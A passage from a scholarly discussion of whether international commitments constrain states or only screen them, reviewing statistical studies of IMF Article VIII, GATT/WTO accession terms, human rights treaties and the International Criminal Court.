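Unmeasured causes bias an ordinary comparison only if μ and ε are correlated. A negative correlation means the comparison overstates the treaty's effect. Von Stein found a correlation of −0.533 for signatories, which is strong evidence of selection. For non-signatories it was −0.339, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero.

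Researchers can use a statistical model to detect causes that nobody measured. They look at states that signed when their circumstances made signing unlikely. Suppose two signatories have similar economies, but the first had a 10% chance of signing and the second a 90% chance, because more of the second state's neighbours had signed. The first state probably had strong reasons of its own for signing.

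The model assumes that unmeasured causes follow a bell curve, so the first state's μ is on average 1.76 standard deviations above the mean, and the second's only 0.20. Multiplying each by −0.533 gives the expected reduction in the state's propensity to restrict payments due to unmeasured causes, which is about 0.94 standard deviations for the first state and 0.10 for the second. If unlikely signatories do restrict payments less than likely ones in similar economic conditions, the difference is evidence of selection.

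To estimate the treaty's effect, von Stein calculated the average non-signatory's chance of restricting payments using the equation for non-signatories. She then recalculated it using the equation for signatories, keeping the country's measured circumstances and propensity to sign the same. The commitment lowered the chance of a restriction by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country freed its payments, and had almost no effect after that. She estimated that selection bias made up between 31% and 95% of the effect that the standard method attributed to the treaty, depending on the year.

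Von Stein's conclusion that the commitment had "little constraining power" is stronger than the estimate for the first year warrants. Simmons and Hopkins point out in their reply that, even on the smallest estimates, a country one year after its last restriction had a 24% chance of imposing another without the commitment and an 11% chance with it.

An effect confined to one year can also have lasting results. Of 100 countries in that position, 76 would avoid restrictions that year if they had not signed, and 89 would if they had. Countries that stay free of restrictions seldom return to them, so most of the 13 extra countries might still have free payments years later, even if the commitment had no further effect.

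### How much of the difference is selection

Simmons and Hopkins accept that selection is a problem but deny that it explains the fall from 27 points to 13. Von Stein had made several other changes to the original analysis. She estimated the effect on the average non-signatory, which was 10 points for countries that had restricted payments in the previous year, against 14 for the average signatory. She also replaced the logit, a standard statistical curve, with the similar probit, and this alone lowered the estimate for countries a year past their last restriction from 26 points to 22.

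Von Stein's largest change was to how the model handled the time since a country last restricted payments. Simmons had fitted smooth curves to the number of years. Von Stein used a straight-line trend, with separate adjustments for countries whose last restriction was zero years and one year earlier. When Simmons and Hopkins added similar adjustments to the original model, without correcting for selection, the estimate for countries one year past their last restriction fell to 12.4 points, close to the 12.9 from von Stein's full model.

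They then made a cleaner comparison by running von Stein's own model twice, once with both correlations set to zero, which removes the correction for selection and changes nothing else. The table shows the estimated reduction in the chance of a restriction, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Years since last restriction | Correction switched off | Correction switched on |
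|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.7 (9.5 to 18.3) | 9.8 (5.9 to 14.2) |
| 1 | 16.4 (2.6 to 30.8) | 12.9 (−3.5 to 28.5) |
| 2 | 2.3 (−4.2 to 9.3) | 1.2 (−5.7 to 8.8) |
| 5 | 1.8 (−2.5 to 6.5) | 1.1 (−3.6 to 5.9) |

Correcting for selection reduces the estimate by 28% in the first row and 21% in the second. Most of the difference between the two original studies therefore comes from other choices, especially the treatment of time.

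This is a strong reply to von Stein's claim about selection, but it does not restore the 27-point figure. With her treatment of time, the estimates are much smaller even without correcting for selection, and the effect still almost disappears in the third row. Von Stein had also tried smooth curves in her selection model. The effect was then slightly larger for countries that had restricted payments the year before and even smaller for countries in their second year of free payments. Her finding that the effect fades quickly doesn't seem to depend on how she handled time.

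Simmons and Hopkins raise two further objections to the selection model. The first is that it relies heavily on its assumptions. The model needs variables that affect signing but not restrictions, so that it can tell an unlikely signatory from a likely one with the same economy. Von Stein includes some variables only in the signing equation, but she does not explain why they should have no other influence on restrictions. Without that justification, the result depends on the assumption that unobserved factors follow a bell curve, which nobody can check.

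Simmons and Hopkins's other objection is to how von Stein estimated the signing equation. Because acceptance is permanent, a state's circumstances in later years cannot explain why it signed. To keep those years from influencing the equation, von Stein added a variable equal to one in every year after a state signed and zero otherwise. Every observation with a value of one is a state that has signed, so increasing the variable's weight always improves the fit, and the weight has no best estimate. In 1,232 observations, the estimated probability of signing is above 99.9999%. Simmons and Hopkins conclude that the estimator is inconsistent, meaning that its estimates would not approach the true values even with unlimited data, and that this alone is reason to reject the results.

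That may be too severe, because the other weights in the signing equation can still be reasonable if only the weight on the added variable grows without limit. Von Stein added that variable so that later years would not affect the other weights. But when a model treats signing as certain, an observation reveals almost nothing about a state's unmeasured reasons for signing. The correlation of −0.533 therefore probably depends on a few dozen of von Stein's 1,288 observations of signatories.

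### Pairing signatories with similar states

Simmons and Hopkins preferred matching. They divided each country's data into six-year periods, with the possible signing in the fifth year. Of the 100 signings in the data, 66 had records for all six years. Another 1,634 periods in which a country did not sign could serve as comparisons.

For each period they estimated the chance that the country would sign, given its measured circumstances. The average was 43% for those that signed and 2% for those that did not, so most potential comparisons were with countries that were very unlikely to sign. They paired each signatory with a non-signatory that had an equal record of past restrictions and a similar estimated chance of signing. They filled gaps in the data in five different ways and repeated the matching each time, finding partners for between 42 and 47 of the 66 signatories.

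They also tried to capture political will by including each country's openness to foreign capital, GATT membership and level of democracy. Openness to capital was the most informative. At any given time, countries with open capital accounts were about five times as likely to accept Article VIII as otherwise similar countries. After matching, signatories and their partners did not differ significantly on any of the 19 most important variables.

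In the year of signing, signatories were 17.7 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their partners (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 35.6). In the year after, the difference was 24.2 points (3.9 to 43.1). The later figure is close to Simmons's original estimate, but its interval is wide, covering both small and very large effects as well as von Stein's figure of 13 points.

Matching avoids the bell-curve assumption, and readers can inspect the pairs to judge whether they are alike. But it can't allow for causes that nobody measured, as Simmons and Hopkins acknowledge. This matters a good deal here because a country may lift its restrictions before it accepts Article VIII. Suppose a new finance minister takes office in January, lifts all restrictions in March and accepts Article VIII in June. Until the previous December, the country may have looked exactly like its matched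 partner. The analysis would attribute the whole change to the treaty, although the minister's arrival caused both the reform and the acceptance.

The estimate for the year of signing is especially hard to interpret, because under the Fund's informal condition a state almost has to show good conduct that year in order to sign. The estimate for the following year is more informative, though the new minister would probably still be in office.

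Matching may also have removed early reformers from the sample, because signatories without partners are dropped. A government that frees its payments three years before signing needs a partner that did the same and then didn't sign, and such partners are scarce when the Fund urges every reformed country to accept Article VIII. This could explain why, in one typical matched sample, the share of signatories restricting payments fell only from 70.5% to 65.9% over the four years before signing. Simmons and Hopkins take that small drop as a sign that reform before signing was much less common than von Stein thought.

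If so, the matched signatories were mostly governments that changed their policy at the last moment, and the measured change in the year of signing would be larger than the change among signatories in general. The estimate may be right for the 45 or so countries it covers but a poor guide to the other acceptances, which make up more than half of the total.

### When the government changes

If the commitment constrains states, some of its effect should remain after a government with different preferences takes over, whereas the effect should vanish if signing only reflected the preferences of the government that signed. Grieco and colleagues argue that earlier studies left out such changes in preferences, and they added shifts in the party orientation of a country's executive to the analysis.

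They too used matching, with a computer search for the pairs that made signatories and non-signatories most alike. When a country's government shifted from right to left, the effect of Article VIII on restrictions weakened but did not disappear. This suggests that signatories comply partly because their governments prefer to. The remaining effect is better evidence of constraint than a comparison of signatories with other states, because the government that wanted the commitment has gone or moved to the left.

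This is still not proof, because party labels are a rough guide to a government's views on payments, and a left-wing government may not want to restrict them. It may also leave payments free because its predecessor dismantled the system for controlling them, which could have happened even if the country had not signed Article VIII.

### A later reanalysis

Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, reanalyzed the data with a model meant to avoid the weaknesses of both methods. Like von Stein, they estimated signing and restricting together, so that unmeasured causes could affect both. They described the link between the unmeasured causes with a copula, a function that specifies how two uncertain quantities vary together, rather than assuming the bell curve. They tried 17 copulas with nine pairs of statistical curves and kept the combination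 that fitted the data best. They also let the strength of the link change with the number of years before or after signing.

They first compared the methods on simulated data, where they knew the true effect and had hidden one of the confounders. Matching was off by 41% to 145%, depending on how they generated the data. A model of the same general kind as von Stein's was off by 2% to 14%, and their flexible version by at most 7%.

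These figures show how much an unmeasured cause can distort matching estimates, but they don't measure the error in Simmons and Hopkins's estimate. The researchers chose how strong to make the hidden cause, and they gave the simulated data a valid instrument, which real treaty data may lack.

In the real data, they estimated that signing made signatories 5.9 percentage points less likely to restrict payments, and would have made non-signatories 10.5 points less likely to do so. They concluded that Simmons was right that Article VIII constrains states and von Stein was right that it screens them, since the countries that stayed out would have had to change more.

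The estimate for signatories is fairly robust. It was almost the same, at 5.7 points, when Braumoeller and colleagues ignored unmeasured causes, and it stayed between 5 and 10 points for a decade after signing. They contrast this with the rapid decline that Simmons reported, but she counted years from a country's last restriction, while they counted from the year it signed. A country that signed long ago can still have had a restriction recently, so both patterns could be correct.

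Their evidence for screening is weaker. The 10.5-point figure for non-signatories fell to 5.7 when they ignored unmeasured causes, so it depends almost entirely on the part of the model that is hardest to check. The estimate is also a prediction about countries that, according to Simmons and Hopkins's figures, were mostly unlikely to sign and resembled few of the countries that did.

The two selection models even differ on the effect of the unmeasured causes of signing. Von Stein found that these causes made signatories less likely to restrict payments. Braumoeller and colleagues found that they made signatories more likely to do so, and suggest that changes of government or something similar reduced signatories' enthusiasm after signing. Averaged over all countries, the link between these causes and payment restrictions in their model was close to zero, with a wide margin of error.

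Their model also needs an instrument. They use the share of all members, and of members in a country's region, that had accepted Article VIII, and they think it unlikely that either affects restrictions except by leading a country to sign. Simmons's results cast doubt on that, because she found that governments restricted payments less when their neighbours also restricted them less. If a region's signatories free their payments, a neighbour may do the same without signing.

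The case for some constraint is therefore stronger than von Stein concluded. Estimates of the effect on signatories range from about 6 to 24 points, and the smaller ones come from the methods that allow for unmeasured causes. There is also little serious doubt that selection occurs, since the Fund's practice produces it and future signatories behaved differently long before they signed. It remains uncertain how much of the raw 50-point gap is due to each, because every estimate depends on an assumption that cannot be tested with the data.

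None of these studies estimates how many governments lifted payment restrictions to meet the Fund's informal entry condition. But the Fund did not directly reward governments for accepting Article VIII or penalise them for staying out, so they had much less reason to reform just to gain entry than they would at an organisation that gives members valuable benefits.

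## Whether demanding WTO terms changed the states that accepted them

Most WTO applicants badly want secure access to other members' markets, and members can withhold it until an applicant has reformed. If entry conditions change states anywhere, they should do so here. The WTO's predecessor, the GATT, also allows an unusual comparison. Until the end of 1994, some developing countries could join it by little more than notification, while others first had to negotiate reforms. If demanding terms constrain states, the countries that had to negotiate should have changed more.

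### Two routes into the GATT

The easy route was Article XXVI:5(c), which covered territories where a ruling GATT member had applied the agreement. Once such a territory controlled its own trade relations, its former ruler could make it a full member by sponsoring it with a declaration. The territory did not have to negotiate, and the other members could not object. Eighteen countries entered this way between 1990 and 1994, including Angola, Fiji, Mali and Namibia. Many hurried to join because the route would close when the WTO replaced the GATT in 1995. Algeria and Cambodia were eligible but reluctant to ask France to sponsor them.

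Everyone else had to go through a working party, a group of interested members that examines an applicant's laws and settles the terms of entry. Any member could hold up the result. Among countries that joined between 1995 and 2001, the median wait from application to entry was 71 months, and China waited almost 15 years. The terms often covered much more than tariffs, including state monopolies, price controls, subsidies and privatisation.

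In the GATT years, members often asked a developing country that wanted to join for little more than a ceiling on most of its existing tariffs, frequently at 50% or higher. They asked for much more after the Uruguay Round, which created the WTO. A member could also now negotiate with an applicant and still refuse to extend WTO benefits to it once it had joined, which gave members a new threat. The United States refused benefits in this way to Georgia, Mongolia and the Kyrgyz Republic.

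### Growth after each kind of entry

Tang and Wei (2008), in *The Value of Making Commitments Externally*, compared the two routes using 42 developing countries that joined between 1990 and 2001, 17 by notification and 25 by negotiation. They measured how each country's growth in income per person changed around the time of entry, and compared this with the change in developing countries that were not joining. If a joiner's growth rises from 1% to 4% while growth elsewhere rises from 1% to 2%, the estimated effect of joining is two percentage points. This method removes the influence of a country's permanent features, such as its geography, and of events that affect all countries in the same year, such as a world recession.

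Relative to the other countries, joiners grew about 2.4 percentage points faster in the year before entry than they had earlier, and their growth stayed high for roughly four more years. That average combines two very different groups. The table shows the estimated change in annual growth for each, in percentage points.

| Year | Entry by negotiation | Entry by notification |
|---|---|---|
| Year before entry | 2.2 | 1.4 |
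| Year of entry | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| First year after | 3.9 | −0.6 |
| Second year after | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| Third year after | 3.3 | −1.4 |
| Fourth year after | 2.6 | −3.3 |
| Fifth year after | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| Later years | 1.7 | −2.7 |

The gains in the middle column add up to an economy about 20% larger by the fifth year. Private investment as a share of national income also rose by about 18% in the third year after a negotiated entry, compared with 3% after entry by notification. Tang and Wei conclude that the reforms required for entry caused the difference.

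The right-hand column is a reason for caution, because joining without conditions can hardly have cut a country's growth by three points a year. Something else must have slowed growth in these countries, and it accounts for part of the gap between the groups. When Tang and Wei controlled for mining, government spending, the price of investment goods, exchange rates and trade, the gap was no longer statistically significant in any year. The gains of the countries that had negotiated shrank but remained significant in most years. But membership may itself affect some of these factors, so controlling for them could hide part of a real effect.

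The negotiating group was also unusual in that 14 of its 25 countries were moving from central planning to markets, and many had been through a deep slump. Average growth in the group was −0.7% a year before entry, so some of the later rise may have been recovery. Tang and Wei reply that these countries joined an average of nearly nine years after their change of regime, and at widely varying dates. In the other 11 countries, growth rose by 2.8 percentage points in the first year after entry and 2.2 in the second, with no clear gain in other years. Recovery after communism can't explain this smaller gain. The former communist countries gained much more, but many were also signing agreements with the European Union, and Tang and Wei concede that the effects of those agreements are hard to separate from the effects of joining the WTO.

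If the terms produced the growth, stricter terms should have produced more of it. Tang and Wei found no significant difference in growth between countries that negotiated under the GATT and those that negotiated under the stricter WTO procedure. They also counted the specific commitments made by 15 WTO entrants and found that commitments did more for growth in countries with weak regulation and rule of law. This is what one would expect if outside commitments make up for a government's inability to bind itself.

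But the evidence for this is thin. Apart from China, with 147 commitments, the countries made between 17 and 29 each. Tang and Wei split the poorly governed countries into groups of five and four, according to whether they had made many commitments or few. Moldova, with 28, counted as having many, while Bulgaria and Croatia, with 27, counted as having few.

### What the former colonies already had

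Countries that entered by notification were former colonies, many of them small islands or poor African states. Many former colonies had also been *de facto* members of the GATT before they formally joined, according to a footnote in *Committing to Grow* (Brotto, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024). They paid no dues and had no vote but could receive the agreement's benefits, so formal entry gave them few new obligations and little new access to markets.

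Countries that negotiated their entry took on reforms and gained better market access at the same time, so the gap between them and countries that did not negotiate combines the effects of both. Only the effect of the reforms would show that entry conditions change conduct, because a country whose exporters win new customers may grow faster even if its government changes nothing.

Growth rose in the year before entry, when new members had not yet received their new trading rights, which gives some support to the reform explanation. However, investors may have built factories in anticipation of those rights. When Tang and Wei allowed for changes in trade, the gain in the second year fell only from 3.3 points to 2.9, so larger trade flows explain little of it. More secure access could still attract investment before it affects trade.

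A better comparison would use countries that gained market access on easy terms. Many earlier entrants come close. Tang and Wei examined 44 countries that joined between 1955 and 1989, when members asked little of developing countries, and found no statistically significant gain. They describe the estimates as much smaller than those for later joiners, but the earlier gains total 8.8 points from the year before entry to the third year after it, about three-quarters of the later joiners' 11.6. The earlier estimates are less certain, but membership on easy terms may also have helped.

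### Whether reformers chose to apply

According to the screening explanation, the governments that applied to join had already decided to open their economies and would have grown faster anyway. In *Joining the Club*, Davis and Wilf tested a simple version of this idea by studying when 144 countries applied to the GATT or WTO between 1948 and 2014. Democracies, allies of existing members, and countries that voted with the United States at the UN applied sooner. Once Davis and Wilf allowed for these political ties, a country's openness to trade did not reliably predict when it applied.

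South Korea had high tariffs and export subsidies when it applied to join the GATT in 1966, and it had received assurances that it would not have to liberalise much. It joined the next year after three working party meetings. Among countries that had to negotiate entry, those politically closer to the United States generally joined faster.

So the GATT also admitted states that had not yet embraced free trade. This is good evidence against screening by trade policy in the GATT period, but weaker evidence about the WTO, which has had far fewer applicants. The ratio of trade to national income is also a poor guide to what a government plans to do. A government could apply while its economy was still closed because it had just decided to open it.

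Tang and Wei tried to isolate the effect of a government's decision to reform by using the long wait between application and entry. If governments apply when they are ready to reform, growth should rise after the application. It did, by 2.7 points in the second year, but the rise had faded by the sixth. Growth then picked up around entry and was 5.3 points higher in the second year of membership. Tang and Wei attribute this second rise to entry because it came after the effect of the decision to reform had worn off.

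They add that governments choose when to apply but have much less control over when they get in. Mexico, for instance, delayed China's entry by being the last member of its working party to sign an agreement with it. This limited control helps to rule out governments timing their entry to coincide with a boom. But members admit an applicant once they are satisfied with its reforms, so the date of entry depends partly on the applicant's conduct. As with the IMF, a change of government could speed up both reform and entry. The test could also understate what the terms achieved, because it leaves out the effect of any steps governments took to comply in advance, soon after applying.

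Tang and Wei's second check was a selection model, the kind von Stein used for the IMF. The term that captures unmeasured causes of joining was not statistically significant, and they conclude that selection did not drive their results. After the correction, countries that had negotiated still grew 2.3 points faster in each of the first two years after entry, compared with about four points in the original estimates. The gains in other years were no longer clear.

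The smaller figures don't show how much selection mattered, because this model also omitted the controls for permanent differences between countries, and that omission alone could have lowered the estimates. An insignificant correction doesn't prove that there was no selection either, especially in a model that predicts membership from only a few measures, such as income, trade and UN votes. These checks make it harder to attribute all the gains to governments that were going to reform anyway, but they can't show how much of the gains the WTO terms caused.

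### Reform while the negotiations continue

Brotto and colleagues looked more closely at the years before entry. They studied 36 economies that joined the WTO between 1995 and 2023, and had enough data to include 32 in their estimates. Nobody had recorded when each applicant carried out each reform, so they counted the written questions that members had put to an applicant and calculated the share it had answered by each year. This index rises from zero to one as the negotiations advance.

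Economies that received more questions also made more commitments (a correlation of 0.69) and passed more trade-related laws (0.77). On average, the new members included in the estimates answered 1,070 questions, made 41 commitments and enacted 141 laws.

Moving from zero to one on the index was associated with 2.7 percentage points more growth a year. At the index's average value of 0.56, this comes to 1.5 extra points a year during the negotiations. The estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level. The effect was about 2.1 points for economies that took longer than the median nine years to join and 0.5 for the rest. Brotto and colleagues think this difference may reflect the larger number of reforms that the slower economies had to make.

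After entry, WTO joiners grew about 3.5 percentage points faster than they would have without joining, while GATT joiners showed no gain. An earlier paper, *WTO accession and growth* (Brotto, Jakubik and Piermartini, 2021), estimated the gain at 30% of national income after five years.

The WTO published that earlier paper, and the 2024 team included one economist at the WTO and another at the IMF, where Tang also worked. Both bodies encourage trade reform, so these results deserve the same scrutiny as a company's study of its own product. The researchers do publish their methods and results, including some results that weaken their case.

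Countries joining the GATT, whose members asked for much less than the WTO's, grew 1.3 percentage points faster than otherwise between application and entry. WTO applicants grew 1.5 points faster, so the more demanding reforms may not explain most of their extra growth.

The index is also flawed because it always rises as the negotiations continue, so it will correlate with any recovery in the same years, whatever the cause. It counts every answer as progress, even a refusal. Viet Nam had answered 655 of its eventual 3,511 questions before its working party first met. And because the index is calculated from the final number of questions, it covers only applicants that got in and leaves out governments that rejected the terms and gave up.

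To address the possibility that growth was driving reform, Brotto and colleagues used as an instrument the progress of another applicant that was nearby or had joined at about the same time. The results barely changed. But neighbours often share an economic history, which could affect growth directly. Estonia and Latvia, for example, both joined in 1999 while recovering from the collapse of the Soviet economy.

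They also ran two falsification tests, which repeat an analysis with deliberately wrong data to see whether the effect disappears. It disappeared when they assigned the index to randomly chosen countries. When they assigned it to random years, the estimate became −2.0 points, significant at the same 10% level as the main result. They treat this as a pass because the effect was no longer positive. But if random dates can produce an apparent loss of two points, an apparent gain of 2.7 points is weaker evidence than it looks.

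Data on leadership turnover better support the view that WTO terms changed the states that accepted them. Of 34 states that joined, only 12 had the same chief executive at application and at entry, so a single reforming leader can't explain most accessions. However, a wider national consensus for reform could outlast a change of leader.

### How Comoros gave up its rice monopoly

The written record of the negotiations is in some ways better evidence than growth of whether terms constrain states, because growth and policy can each change without the other. Brotto and colleagues reproduce an exchange with Comoros, an island state in the Indian Ocean where a state company, ONICOR, had the sole right to import ordinary rice.

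When WTO members asked why only one company could import a staple food, Comoros replied in June 2020 that it wanted to keep the monopoly to guarantee supplies and quality and to stabilise prices. Members then asked it to end the monopoly before joining, and pointed out that it could keep the company and let others compete. The following year, Comoros said that it was considering opening the market, and that it planned to study the effects and review the 1982 law behind the monopoly. It then asked the World Bank for an assessment.

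By October 2022 members had repeated the request and offered to work with Comoros on a suitable date for the change to take effect if it changed the law before entry. The government issued a decree ending the monopoly on 30 June 2023, and Comoros joined the WTO in 2024.

The government's initial refusal makes this case persuasive. It first defended the monopoly, then gave way to a specific demand from members while its application was still pending. A government that had already planned the reform would have had little reason to defend the monopoly. The World Bank's assessment may have helped to change the government's mind, but the government requested it after members had begun to press for reform.

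Viet Nam's investment law, the other main example, is less clear. Members objected to rules that treated foreign investors differently from domestic ones, and Viet Nam passed a single law for both in 2005, before it joined in 2007. But it had told members in 2003 that it was already considering such a law. Members may have influenced the law's content or sped up its passage. The government had planned to submit it in 2006 but moved the date up to October 2005. When members asked the government to list all restricted sectors in the law, it declined and promised a separate decree.

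The two cases show that members' questions sometimes led to new laws, but not how often, because Brotto and colleagues chose both to illustrate their argument. The Comoros case is about as close as the record comes to showing that a government changed a policy because of an entry condition.

### Tariffs, trade and wider reform

Evidence on policy across many countries is harder to find. Brotto and colleagues tried to include tariffs, but the data covered only about a quarter of their sample and were mostly missing for the years before entry. They did compare their index with published measures of reform, and found that as negotiations advanced, applicants tended to liberalise trade, finance and product markets and improve the quality of their regulation. Labour-market reforms showed no such pattern.

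That is more likely if governments were reforming to gain entry than if they had a broad programme of their own. But labour reforms are often especially unpopular, so a government might avoid them even if it had chosen the other reforms itself.

In *The Divergent Effects of Joining International Organizations*, Allee and Scalera (2012) distinguished early members, automatic entrants and countries that went through a rigorous accession. They collected their own data on what each country had to do to join, including its tariff and other commitments, the rounds of questions it faced and the length of the process. Across all countries from 1950 to 2006, they found that trade increased most for the countries that liberalised most in order to join, especially in their first years of membership. Countries that did little or nothing to join saw no increase.

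Studies of imports show a similar pattern. In *The WTO Promotes Trade, Strongly But Unevenly*, Subramanian and Wei found that membership was associated with much higher imports in industrial countries but not in most developing ones. The exceptions were developing countries that joined after the Uruguay Round, under the tougher terms. In a 2005 version of the paper, they reported that trade did not increase in sectors that governments had left protected.

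Imports reflect a country's trade policy more directly than growth does, because a country that keeps its barriers high should not import much more after joining. These findings make it unlikely that access to foreign markets explains everything. They show that membership without liberalisation achieved little for most developing countries, but not how much of the liberalisation would have happened without the entry terms. China's trade grew from 25% of its national income when it applied in 1986 to 43% when it joined in 2001, according to Davis and Wilf, but its leaders had their own reasons to open the economy.

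The WTO accession record is stronger evidence of constraint than the IMF's Article VIII. Members demanded specific changes, at least some governments made changes they had first resisted, and trade rose where countries had liberalised. The size of the effect is much less certain than the growth estimates suggest, since each could include the effects of economic recovery, better market access or reforms that governments had already planned.

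### Whether the reforms last

Governments also join with promises they have yet to carry out. According to the WTO's material on accession, these promises become part of the WTO agreement, so other members can bring a case if a new member breaks them. In 2004 the United States complained that China was giving tax rebates to domestic makers of integrated circuits, contrary to its entry terms, and China agreed to stop.

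This gives the terms some force once admission is no longer an incentive. But one dispute shows only that members can enforce a promise when they notice a breach and care enough to act. Tang and Wei looked for a record of how well each country had kept its entry commitments and found none. The WTO's regular reviews of members' trade policies mostly describe the policies without checking them against each promise. Comoros joined with one large promise still to keep, a value added tax that its government has scheduled for 2027.

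## Evidence from human rights, criminal court and nuclear treaties

Governments reform to enter the WTO because membership secures their exporters' access to foreign markets. Human rights treaties, the International Criminal Court (ICC) and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) offer no such benefit. They also differ in how burdensome joining is and how easily others can detect a breach. Better detection should help a treaty constrain its members and screen out governments that expect to break its rules.

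### Human rights treaties

A government can ratify most human rights treaties without changing anything first. No working party examines its laws, monitoring afterwards is usually limited, and other states seldom retaliate for a breach.

*Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway 2002) compares the records of 166 countries over nearly forty years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified a treaty generally had better records than those that had not, but the gap was small. *Two Cheers for International Law*, Hathaway's summary for general readers, adds that members of the Convention against Torture had almost the same torture records as non-members. The members included Algeria, China, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and Turkey, all with documented records of serious abuse.

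She then asked whether ratifiers did better than one would expect from their circumstances, such as wealth, democracy and war. She also controlled for each country's rating in the previous year and, in most of the analyses, for its permanent features. To capture slow effects, she counted the years since ratification instead of recording only whether a state had joined.

Her main tables on global and regional treaties contain 21 analyses, some of which repeat the same comparison with different controls. Twelve show no statistically reliable relationship between ratification and conduct. In seven, ratifiers had worse records than expected. In only two did they have better records, and neither result persisted when she changed the specification.

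Hathaway suggests that ratification may sometimes make conduct worse, because a government under foreign pressure can ratify a treaty, take credit for its stated position and avoid more demanding reforms. But she could not rule out a "perverse selection effect", in which governments with worse records are more likely to ratify. Hollyer and Rosendorff describe one version of this, in which autocrats sign to show their resolve. Monitors may also know more about abuses in countries that ratify, which would make those countries' records look worse. Hathaway thought this unlikely to explain her results, partly because the American government reports she used for some ratings tended to be more lenient towards countries that had just ratified.

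The clearest sign of screening comes from two optional provisions. A member of the Convention against Torture can accept Article 21, which lets other states complain about it. A member of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights can accept an Optional Protocol, which lets individuals complain. Countries that accepted these provisions generally had much better records than those that had not. But when Hathaway controlled for countries' circumstances, most of her analyses showed no reliable improvement. She thought that countries with better practices might have been more willing to accept the provisions, as one would expect if the prospect of complaints deterred the others.

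### Comparing states that were equally willing to join

Hathaway's controls can't fully allow for the fact that states choose to ratify. Hill (2010), in *Estimating the Effects of Human Rights Treaties on State Behavior*, points out that several characteristics that affect repression also affect whether a state commits to a treaty. The typical ratifier had more of the features that go with good human rights practices, so a simple comparison should have made the treaties look better than they were. Hill matched ratifiers with similar non-ratifiers and found no improvement under the torture convention or the civil and political rights covenant, but better results under the women's rights convention (CEDAW).

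Hill could match states only on measured characteristics. Yonatan Lupu (2013), in *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment*, tried to estimate an unmeasured one, a state's willingness to join treaties. He borrowed a method that political scientists use to place legislators on a scale based on their votes. Legislators who nearly always vote together end up close together on the scale, and their positions help predict how they will vote on a new bill. Lupu treated each decision to join or stay out of a treaty as a vote, so a state's position helps predict whether it will join another treaty.

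Suppose states A, B and C are equally rich and democratic. A and C have each joined eight of ten earlier treaties, while B has joined two. A then joins the torture convention, and B and C do not. Matching only on wealth and democracy might pair A with B, but B's history suggests that it had little interest in treaties of this kind. C is a better comparison because it seemed about as likely to join as A. If A then tortures less than C, the treaty is a more plausible explanation than it would be for a difference between A and B.

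Lupu found that CEDAW improved respect for women's rights, but he found no reliable effect of the torture convention or the covenant.

| Subject | Hathaway | Hill | Lupu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torture (Convention against Torture) | Worse than expected, but only without controls for countries' permanent features | No improvement | No reliable effect |
| Civil and political rights (the covenant) | No reliable relationship | No improvement | No reliable effect |
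| Women's rights | No reliable relationship, for an earlier convention on political rights | Improvement under CEDAW | Improvement under CEDAW |

Lupu's method is an advance, but a record of joining treaties shows a willingness to join, which may differ from a willingness to comply. A government that ratifies every treaty for show would look the same on his scale as one that ratifies every treaty and intends to comply. The scale may also lag behind events, since a country's earlier treaty record won't show that a reforming government has just taken power.

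CEDAW may have had better results because of what it demands. Outsiders can read a discriminatory law or count the women in a parliament, whereas torture happens in secret. Rulers who depend on torture to stay in power also have more to lose by giving it up than by changing an inheritance law. None of these studies tests either explanation directly.

Researchers also disagree about where human rights treaties work. Simmons argues that citizens use treaties in court and in campaigns, which suggests that a treaty's effect should depend on the type of government. Hathaway found some support for this among full democracies. Those that ratified the earlier women's convention had more women in parliament than expected, and those that accepted the Optional Protocol had better civil liberties. But full democracies that ratified the torture convention had worse torture ratings than expected, and most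 of the encouraging results disappeared when she included less fully democratic countries. In *Democracy and Compliance with Human Rights Treaties*, Hill and Watson (2019) built a new measure of women's rights, let CEDAW's effect vary by country, and found that the effect did not depend on how democratic a country was.

### Human rights promises with a trade penalty

Some trade agreements let one party withdraw benefits if the other violates human rights. If weak enforcement is the problem, these "hard" clauses should succeed where ordinary human rights treaties fail, and an earlier study by Emilie Hafner-Burton found that they did. Spilker and Böhmelt (2012), in *The Impact of Preferential Trade Agreements on Governmental Repression Revisited*, argue that this result reflected selection. A government that expects to violate such a clause can seek an agreement without one and get the same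 trade without risking a penalty. The European Union's agreement with Chile had a hard clause, but neither side expected serious violations. After matching countries in data from the mid-1970s to 2009, Spilker and Böhmelt found that the clauses probably did not improve human rights.

Their theory requires that a government can get the same trade without the clause, which is plausible when both parties are indifferent to it. But if a trading partner with a large market refuses to sign any agreement without the clause, a repressive government must either accept it or give up the trade. The government is then more like a WTO applicant, and the clause could constrain it. So their results are better evidence about clauses that governments were free to avoid than about a condition that members impose on everyone.

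### Who joined the International Criminal Court

The ICC tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. A government can join without first showing that its army behaves well, but its leaders may later face prosecution. *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court* (Simmons and Danner, 2010) explains that the founders closed off most of the usual ways for governments to avoid their treaty obligations. Members have to accept the whole treaty, apart from a temporary opt-out that only France and Colombia had used by then. The prosecutor can open cases without waiting for a government to ask. Heads of state have no immunity. The court takes a case only if national courts are unwilling or unable to handle it properly, but its own judges decide whether that is so.

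A government can't refer only its enemies. When Uganda asked the court to look into crimes by the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group, the prosecutor announced that he would investigate all crimes in the north of the country, including any by government forces.

Many members are peaceful countries with reliable courts, as we would expect if these terms merely screened out governments with something to fear. But Simmons and Danner found that autocracies with few checks on their leaders and a recent civil conflict also joined in surprising numbers. Other things being equal, these autocracies were more likely to join than democracies with a recent conflict.

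Simmons and Danner explain this as an attempt by governments to constrain themselves. Suppose an autocrat wants to end a civil war and promises to stop attacking villages. The rebels have no reason to believe him, since no domestic court or election can punish him for breaking his word. Joining the ICC exposes him to prosecution if the attacks continue, which makes his promise more credible. A democracy has other ways to hold its leaders to account, so it gains less from joining but still risks prosecution. In the countries least able to make credible promises on their own, ratification coincided with tentative steps towards reducing violence and making peace.

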